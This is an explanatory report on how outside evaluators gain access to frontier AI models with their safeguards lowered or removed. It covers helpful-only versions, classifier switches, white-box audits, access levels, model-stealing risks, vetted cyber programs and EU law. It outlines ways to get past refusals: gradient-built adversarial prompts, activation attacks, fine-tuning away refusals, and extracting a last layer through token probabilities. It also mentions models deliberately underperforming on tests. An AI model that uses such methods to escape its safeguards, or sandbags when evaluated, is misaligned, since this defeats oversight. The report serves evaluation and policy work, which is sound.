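A developer only has to host a base model or a helpful-only version for evaluators to send it prompts and read its answers. However, a chat API may put user and assistant labels around each prompt, and base models often refuse harmful requests in that format. Evaluators therefore need an interface that passes plain text straight to the base model. They also need a large query quota, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often took tens or hundreds of attempts to match their reasoning-trained versions.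 At 256 attempts per question, a set of 500 questions requires 128,000 answers.

The developer can switch the classifiers off for a single account. An evaluator with this option and access to both the chat model and a helpful-only version can test each model with the classifiers on and off. Testing the helpful-only version with the classifiers on, for example, gives an idea of how much the classifiers would stop after a jailbreak had got past the chat model's refusals.

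Raw reasoning is the model's full chain of thought, which a developer might show customers only in summary. It can help an evaluator tell whether the model tried to solve a problem and failed or chose not to answer. Developers have a commercial reason to hide it, because a competitor that collected enough chains of thought could train its own model on them.

Token probabilities help an evaluator measure rare behavior. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who samples 1,000 responses still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance directly by multiplying those of the answer's successive tokens:

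P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The calculation doesn't replace sampling, because it covers only one wording and a dangerous answer could be worded in many ways.

Some multiple-choice tests, including the Safety Gap Toolkit's, also depend on the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D. If an API returned only the five most likely tokens and the model was about to refuse, those five might not include any of the letters. The evaluator would need an API that also returns probabilities for tokens the evaluator specifies.

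To fine-tune a model through an API, the evaluator uploads examples, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model and hosts it. A filter on training data would presumably reject examples of harmful compliance, so the evaluator would need an exemption. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks were short, so they would be a small job for such a service. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss would be harder to offer to outsiders because it also involved a web browser and hacking exercises.

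A training objective, or loss function, is the formula that training tries to minimize. In ordinary fine-tuning it measures how far the model's output is from the examples. An evaluator who wanted to remove refusals without damaging the model might instead use something like this:

loss = error on examples of compliance + λ × change in answers to harmless questions

The number λ sets how strongly the training protects the model's other behavior. An objective like this might have reduced the damage that FAR.AI's fine-tuning did to some models' harmless answers. A server can run this training, but the developer has to accept a formula or code from someone else.

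Activations and gradients are the most sensitive information in the table, but an evaluator doesn't always have to see them. A server could find the refusal direction in a model's activations, suppress it and return only the model's answers. The evaluator would see how the model behaves without refusals, and the developer would reveal little about the model's internals. Exploratory research is harder to run this way, because researchers often don't know in advance which values they need to examine.

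### What researchers used and asked for

Published research gives some idea of how much access evaluations need. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers. They classified the papers by subject and by how the researchers had reached the models:

| Subject | Papers | Own organization's model | API only | Open-source model | More than one of these |
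|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

They also categorized what the researchers did with each model. Almost all the papers involved sampling. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, were the most likely to involve reading or changing activations. Evaluation papers rarely used more than sampling and comparisons between related models.

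In interviews, researchers also said that sampling was enough for many evaluations if they could automate it, though they would like to fine-tune the models as well. Some warned that so many samples could cost too much for academics. They also expected sampling to become less adequate as models grew more capable and testers had a wider range of bad behavior to worry about.

This is good evidence that people can do useful evaluations through an API, but weaker evidence that an API is enough. The papers show what researchers did with the access they had, so they can't include tests that nobody was able to run. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access strongly influenced which projects they pursued.

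Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build research APIs with five features beyond ordinary sampling:

- information about the model, including which version is answering
- token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with details of how the developer carries it out
- model families, meaning related models that differ in a known way, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning

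Model families would be especially useful for testing unmitigated models. If a developer offered a base model, a helpful-only version and a chat model from the same pretraining, evaluators could measure the effects of post-training and refusals separately. Evaluators also need to know how a model was trained to interpret its behavior correctly. One researcher attributed a model's behavior to training on human feedback, then learned from credible sources that the model had received no such training.

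Access has improved in some ways since 2023. The survey's list of access types didn't include raw reasoning, which has become important with reasoning models. Charnock and colleagues note that some outside evaluators now receive it, and that customers have been able to fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with scores and design details. But token probabilities have become harder to get, because OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after researchers used the probabilities to extract part of a model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still described outside evaluators' access as inconsistent and often limited to days.

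### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers need a way to state what an evaluator received. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it. Each level includes the access from the levels above it in this table:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
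| AL1 | Sampling, including from helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints; raw reasoning; switches for the classifiers | Broad outline of the training data; system prompt; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning; token probabilities; choice of sampling method; classifier responses | Tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | A significant increase in capability |
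| AL3 | All activations and gradients; custom training objectives; direct access to the classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A very large increase in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

AL1, the lowest access level, is therefore enough to test a model without safeguards, because this scheme counts access to helpful-only versions as black-box. The label fits the interface, but it could make the access sound less sensitive than it is. A stranger with black-box access to a helpful-only model could do more harm than one who can read the token probabilities of a chat model that refuses harmful requests.

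AL1 also requires more access than outside evaluators have usually reported receiving. None of the outside tests described earlier clearly involved a helpful-only model, and evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2 using existing safeguards. They considered AL3 experimental because, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may allow more access.

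The levels describe access more precisely than "black-box" or "grey-box", but people still apply them differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense and security think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), uses the same three levels. But it places raw reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1. Evaluators who report having had "AL1 access" should therefore also list the tools they had.

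Time and access can partly substitute for each other. An evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples for a precise result, and so can learn more from a short test. But deeper tools take longer to learn and set up, so a week of access to activations may be of little use to a team that spends most of it getting its code to run.

### The case for seeing inside the model

Failing to find a dangerous ability with prompts is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that white-box access gives auditors better ways to search for such abilities and some evidence of their absence.

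Gradients, which a tester can compute with access to the weights, make the search for prompts more effective. With black-box access, a tester changes a prompt, looks at the response and tries again. A gradient shows how small changes in the input would affect the chance of a chosen response, so the tester can look for changes that make the model more likely to comply. Gradients are harder to use with text than with images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers have found ways around this, and the resulting prompts often look like nonsense that a person wouldn't think to try.

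An auditor can also attack the model's activations directly. This takes less computation than searching for a prompt, and some failures may be easier to cause this way because activations represent ideas more abstractly. A model that keeps refusing under this attack will probably resist adversarial prompts too. Research on image models supports this inference, though Casper and colleagues describe the method as still under development. In later unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, small changes to the activations or weights recovered knowledge that prompts had failed to reach.

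As an example of evidence that a behavior is absent, Casper and colleagues describe a test of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but the next question might still produce a different result. If a simple classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't tell which kind of user was speaking, the model would be much less likely to treat them differently. An evaluator could similarly use a classifier to test whether a model distinguishes correct from incorrect statements about a dangerous subject. A negative result would still be uncertain, because the model might represent the distinction in a way the classifier couldn't detect.

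Black-box results can also mislead. Testers choose the prompts, so their assumptions influence what they find. Developers who know the test questions can train a model to answer them safely without fixing the underlying problem. If testers can't separate the model from its filters, they can't tell from a blocked answer which of the two needs work.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own results. The success of a fine-tuning test can depend on this access. Developers may spend weeks or months finding suitable settings for training a large model. An evaluator who has to guess them might train the model badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

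Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for deeper access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, comparing black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how a company deploys it.

#### How much the deeper methods add in practice

The microscope comparison may overstate what interpretability tools can do. In Bucknall and Trager's interviews, one researcher was fairly confident that no interpretability method was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety. The field has advanced since 2023, but Charnock and colleagues note that the evidence for white-box testing still comes from open models. That evidence is strongest for fine-tuning and tampering tests, in which evaluators change a model and then measure its answers. Evaluators can therefore benefit from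 deeper access without having to interpret the model's internals.

Black-box tests also have the advantage of showing how a system behaves in practice. This is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. An auditor who interferes with activations may cause behavior that no user could cause. The advantage is smaller for a helpful-only model, since users don't get its answers either.

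Attacks developed using one model's weights can also work on another model through an API. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts first developed in white-box attacks on open models. An evaluator without white-box access to a closed model can use the same method, but it may miss weaknesses specific to that model and doesn't test what fine-tuning it could bring out.

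The access an evaluator needs depends on the threat. Sampling a good helpful-only version is probably enough to estimate what someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. Estimating what a thief could do with the weights also requires fine-tuning, because the thief could train the model further. Gradients and activations matter most when the evaluator suspects that the model is deliberately underperforming, or when the developer claims to have removed knowledge from it.

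### Running the deeper tests without handing over the weights

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access as an alternative to giving every auditor a copy of the model. An auditor can run any process on the model through an API but can't copy its weights. For example, the auditor might ask the server to compute gradients, use them to improve a prompt, and return the prompt and the model's response.

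A developer can give auditors full access to a mock version of the model and its data, so they can write and debug their tests on it. The auditors then submit the finished code, and the developer runs it on the real model. This lets auditors design unusual tests without holding the real weights. A mock model won't behave exactly like the real one, though, so they may need several rounds to get a test right.

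The developer must also be careful about what the server returns. Casper and colleagues say that an auditor could safely see a small sample of the weights, but might be able to reconstruct weights from other information, such as the products of weights and activations. Banning the export of weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect them. They suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request, and describe designing an API that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

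Auditors could instead work at the developer's premises, on machines that hold the model, and use white-box tools freely while the developer controlled what left the building. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation but considered it not feasible in 2025.

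Under these proposals, evaluators could run deep tests without a release of the weights, but they may not be able to get that access today. Someone at the developer has to build the tools, check the requests and help when the code fails, and a developer under pressure to release a model may not have anyone to spare.

### What an evaluator can't get through an API

#### Freedom to change the model

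An API can offer many kinds of modification, but the evaluator has to ask for each one. Someone with the weights can merge the model with another, cut out parts of it, restore knowledge that the developer filtered out, or try hundreds of training settings without asking anyone. An API could support any one of these experiments. But if each one needs approval and new software, the evaluator will try fewer of them and may miss an effective method, since researchers often find one through failed attempts.

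This limit matters most before an open-weight release, because anyone will be able to make such changes afterward. The developer also has less reason to withhold the weights from trusted evaluators, since it plans to publish them. It still has some reason, because the tests might persuade it to cancel the release.

#### Knowing which model is answering

An evaluator who uses an API normally has to trust the developer about which model is on the server. That model may differ from the released version for innocent reasons. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may alter a model considerably during 20 business days of testing, so evaluators may test something quite different from what is released. Anthropic took some of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and an outside evaluator could easily be given such a snapshot too.

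Evaluators can repeat a fixed set of prompts every day to check whether the model seems to have changed, but this doesn't show whether it matches the model that customers will use. With an open-weight model, anyone can compare the file they tested with the file the developer published. For closed models, Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data. They caution that these proofs probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large-scale computations.

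#### Independence from the developer

The developer can record everything an evaluator sends to its server. If it reads those records, it learns the test questions and could train later models to do well on them, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators may also hesitate to upload hazardous data or their best attack methods, and a government evaluator might be unable to use classified questions.

Through an API, the developer can also cap the number of requests, end the test on a fixed date or refuse a particular experiment. Evaluators can't repeat a test once the developer retires the model, which is why Bucknall and Trager asked for stable versions. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can repeat the test years later and let other researchers check the result.

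### How access to an unmitigated model could go wrong

#### Misuse and stolen accounts

Anyone who controls an account with API access to a helpful-only model can get answers to dangerous questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use this access to plan a cyberattack. Someone who stole an honest evaluator's login could do the same. Hurel and colleagues cite a theft from August 2025, when attackers took access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to extract large volumes of customer data. An evaluator's credentials could be an equally attractive target.

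Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project supported by Google. They rate letting evaluators query a model as carrying a high risk that someone bypasses its safeguards and a medium risk of harmful use. These are judgments about closed models in general. The risk of harmful use is probably higher for a helpful-only model, which has few or no refusals to bypass.

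They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could use it to insert a hidden flaw or remove safety controls. The developer can avoid much of this danger by hosting a separate copy of the model for each evaluator on its own servers, so that no change reaches the version customers use.

#### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it. *Can't Hide Behind the API* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers cheaply trained smaller models to mimic commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere accurately. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Imitating a chat model's full range of abilities is much harder. In 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries for this purpose, but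 this remains an allegation.

Copying a helpful-only version would be more dangerous, because the imitation could also learn to answer harmful requests. Query limits make copying harder, but they also restrict legitimate tests that need hundreds of attempts per question.

#### Working out the model's design from token probabilities

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how much token probabilities can reveal. In its last step, a language model takes a list of h internal values and multiplies it by a matrix W. The result is a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

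scores = W × internal values

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the list of internal values. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has 4,096 internal values at this point and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns of W. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each response would give five numbers, but after two independent responses, any third list would be a mixture of the first two. An attacker can send many random prompts and count the independent lists that come back, and the count stops rising at h. When the researchers tried this on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped at almost exactly 2,048, the model's true width. An attacker can also use singular value decomposition to recover W itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

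Commercial APIs didn't return every score, but some returned probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the full lists of scores by varying these adjustments over many queries. They extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200 and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost less than $2,000.

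The attack didn't come close to copying a working model. In LLaMA 7B, a matrix of this size would contain about 131 million numbers, or roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack, so these costs apply to the services as they were in early 2024. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes an extension that looks one layer deeper for signs that the model passes information through fewer dimensions than its width suggests.

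This gives developers a reason to restrict who gets detailed probabilities and how many they get. Vetted evaluators could still have them at little risk, since a model's width is a trade secret of limited use to someone planning an attack.

### Measures that reduce the risks

Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators before they get access and giving them only what their test requires. An evaluator studying cyberattacks, for example, might get a model with only the cyber classifiers turned off. Multifactor authentication and hardware keys make an account harder to steal, and credentials that expire automatically keep old accounts from being used to break in. Contracts can require evaluators, who may have thousands of dangerous answers in saved transcripts, to report breaches and destroy data afterward.

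Logging helps the developer notice a stolen account or an attempt to copy the model, but it also lets the developer see the tests. As a compromise, a separate security team could review the logs and keep them from the people who train the models. Evaluators would still have to trust the developer to maintain that separation. Bucknall and Trager suggest that an independent organization might eventually manage access, which could reduce the conflict of interest.

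For work with the weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves and environments that don't allow exports. A secure enclave is a protected area of hardware that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. It could in principle keep the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. But Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

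On-site work reduces the risk of remote theft but not the risk from a dishonest insider. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be less of a danger than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They suggest borrowing rules from financial auditing, such as confidentiality training, limits on conflicts of interest and penalties for breaches.

### Why a weight release is harder to contain

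Giving evaluators or researchers a model's weights can lead to a leak, as it did with Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers without adequately restricting access to the files. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Vetting the recipients wasn't enough, because one copy could be shared with anyone.

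A leak from an API can also be irreversible. If an intruder gets working instructions for an attack from a helpful-only model, closing the account won't erase them. But it will stop the intruder from asking follow-up questions, and the developer may be able to check its logs to see what the model revealed. Someone with the weights can keep asking questions, retrain the model for new purposes and pass it on, and the developer will have no log of this.

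## Services and laws that give access to less restricted models

Companies have offered base models through APIs for years. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and the first versions continued whatever text a customer sent. The ada and babbage models that Carlini and colleagues partly extracted were GPT-3 models. OpenAI didn't sell general access to the base version of GPT-4, but it let some researchers query it.

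Customers can also rent base models that other developers have published. Thinking Machines Lab launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers train open-weight models, including some base models, on the company's servers and then sample from the result. They write the code that sets the training objective and the servers do the computing, so fine-tuning with a custom objective already works remotely. Tinker is weaker evidence about what developers of closed models would offer, because the company doesn't have to keep published weights secret.

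### Anthropic's releases for vetted users

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving approved customers their strongest models with looser safeguards in particular subjects. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this strategy selective access and points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software under a program called Project Glasswing. In June it gave the same partners Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. For biomedical researchers, Anthropic planned a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. A test of "Mythos 5" could therefore involve either configuration, so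 the tester has to state which.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) still go to an older model. Approved customers can get Mythos 5.1 through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. The life sciences program gives them safeguards designed for professional research and keeps all other safeguards on.

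The two versions are the same model, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards that differ. Anthropic has published a few such comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents' programming skills, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap mostly reflects how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, since the benchmark doesn't measure dangerous work.

Anthropic widened access by dividing its cyber program into three tiers on October 6 and adding Mythos 5.2 in November. By the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

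### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. After a customer is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for chosen users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to switch it on. In principle, an approved customer could send the same request with Daybreak on and off to measure how much the standard refusals limit the model's answers.

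The details of both companies' cyber programs come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and from OpenAI's help pages as they stood around the end of November:

| Tier | Who can apply | What the looser safeguards are for | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | No default limit on an organization's users |
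| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids | Research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
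| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organizations | Advanced security assessments, with fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra as well | The specialized model GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Applicants have to prove who they are and secure their accounts. OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires background checks, limits on outgoing network connections and devices that the organization controls. Applicants also have to show that they do this kind of work, for example with a testing accreditation or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

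The two companies loosen their safeguards in different ways. Mythos is the same model as Fable, whereas OpenAI gave its cyber models extra training. In April, OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber as a variant "trained to be cyber-permissive", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is built on GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI trained it to better find unknown vulnerabilities and chain exploits, and that it refuses less.

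If GPT-5.6-Cyber outscores GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator can't tell how much of the gain comes from fewer refusals and how much from greater skill. To separate them, the evaluator could also run GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak on. But the cyber model has an advantage for worst-case testing because its developer has trained it for the task. Such training is part of what Adler wanted companies to do before they judged a model safe.

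OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate program for biology, which offers a "less restricted version" of OpenAI's services to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

### What the developer still monitors

Vetted customers get looser safeguards on condition that someone can still check for misuse. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos by default, with exemptions for some customers. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access to the cyber program if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

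Many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their prompts, and evaluators have the same worry about their test questions. In late November, Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system meant to address this. Metz explains how it works in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer stores its prompts and the model's responses in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversation and alerts Anthropic without giving it access to the data.

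A similar system could help evaluators by keeping their questions away from the people who train the models, while leaving some chance of detecting a stolen account. However, a test of dangerous capabilities would set off alerts constantly, so the software would need a way to recognize authorized tests. OpenAI is trying a different approach, private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its servers process them. Metz says this work is in alpha testing.

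### Why vetted access falls short of an unmitigated model

None of these programs offers a model without safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes "adjusted safeguards" for approved customers. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes using Claude "with safeguards removed" in the trials where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. It says that giving trusted parties such a version is important in limited cases.

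The first difference is the range of subjects. Anthropic's cyber program changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology classifiers still apply if a penetration tester asks about growing a pathogen. Even in cybersecurity, Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. OpenAI likewise says Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or all refusals.

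Lifting Mythos's cyber or biology safeguards leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's refusal training remains and it can still refuse requests, as Mythos 5.1 did in some of Anthropic's own biology tests.

The terms of use would also rule out some tests. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Evaluators often write such requests to find out whether a model will comply. An exercise on a simulated network that the evaluator owns would fit the rules more easily, since both companies allow work on systems the customer is authorized to test. An evaluator would probably need a separate agreement for anything more hostile.

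Still, these programs are good evidence that developers can vary safeguards by customer, subject and request without releasing the weights. Developers have also had to build identity checks, user limits and monitoring that would suit evaluators. A developer that can lift its cyber classifiers for a customer's team of 75 can presumably do the same for an outside evaluator. Serving a helpful-only model this way would be riskier, because a stolen account would give access to every restricted subject.

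### What EU law lets the Commission demand

Customers and most evaluators depend on the developer's consent for access, but the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to obtain it. *Article 92* of the Act, as of July 2026, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the office lacks enough information to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The article doesn't provide for routine tests before each release.

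For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that doesn't give access faces fines. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

"Further appropriate technical means" could cover almost anything. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, makes it more specific. Under Article 2 of that regulation, the access must suit the aims of the evaluation and may include:

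- an API, internal access or source code
- the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the provider's employees have, and potentially more

The provider must also make sure no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the service, which matters for tests that need hundreds of attempts per question.

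The Commission may also order the provider to disable any logging that could record its access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would keep the test questions from the provider, but the Commission and its experts would have to watch for stolen accounts themselves. The regulation requires appointed experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

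Suitable experts may be hard to find, because the organizations with the most experience of testing closed models have often gained it by working with developers. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert.

#### Whether the Commission could demand a model without safeguards

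Neither Article 92 nor Article 2 of the implementing regulation expressly mentions disabled safeguards or helpful-only models, so one can only infer whether the Commission could demand them.

There are good arguments that the Commission could require access to a less restricted model. A classifier that blocks the Commission's questions looks like a technical constraint that impedes an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. If the provider's employees can use a helpful-only version, employee-level access would seem to include it. If the Commission obtained the weights, its experts could train away the refusals.

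A provider could reply that the rule covers constraints on access, such as slow servers or request caps, and that refusals are part of how the model behaves. It could also argue that a helpful-only version is a different model from the one being evaluated. The provider's case seems weakest for classifiers, which run separately and which developers already switch off for AISI. It is stronger when no helpful-only version exists, because neither article clearly requires a provider to make one.

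### The Code of Practice's wording

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, has the clearest wording on this question. It gives providers one way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to the most advanced models. The chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations it covers.

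Under Appendix 3.4 of the chapter, the teams that evaluate a signatory's model should, where appropriate, have access to its activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought. They should also have access to the version or versions with "the fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". Appendix 3.5 extends the same access to independent external evaluators and bars the signatory from storing or analyzing their test runs without permission.

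| Text | Legal force | Who gets access | Versions without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | The Commission and experts it appoints | Not mentioned |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 2 | Binding | The Commission and experts it appoints | Not mentioned; arguably covered by the rule on constraints |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Voluntary | The provider's own evaluation teams and independent external evaluators | The version or versions with the fewest mitigations, where appropriate |

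The Code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under it, testers should be as skilled at elicitation as the attackers they are worried about, using fine-tuning if necessary, and should check whether the safeguards withstand attacks. A provider that followed all of this would test its model both with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommended.

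The wording gives providers some ways to avoid offering a helpful-only version. "If it exists" means that a company without one can offer whatever version has the fewest mitigations, perhaps a chat model with its classifiers off. A provider could also use "as appropriate" to argue that a particular test doesn't need a helpful-only version. A signatory can skip external evaluation altogether if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

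The Commission might also use the Code to interpret its own powers. If signatories accept that evaluators sometimes need the least restricted version, they will find it harder to argue that the Commission's experts don't. This too is an inference, since a voluntary commitment to one group of evaluators doesn't determine what the law requires for another.

### Access that depends on agreement

The UK's AISI has no comparable legal power and relies on developers' cooperation. It has still regularly tested models with the classifiers off, a form of access that the EU's binding texts don't expressly provide for.

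Developers can stop cooperating with outside testers, or a government can make them stop. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release. Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design later tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release, but it doesn't specify which safeguards were off.

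On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because of a US export control directive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept their access to the preview version, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations with the government's approval.

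ENISA wasn't conducting an evaluation under Article 92, so its case doesn't test the Commission's power, but it does point to a possible conflict. If the Commission requested a model that a US order prohibited its developer from sharing abroad, the developer might have to break either EU or US rules. Testing on US premises might avoid transferring the weights, but an order barring foreign organizations from using the model at all would block those tests too.
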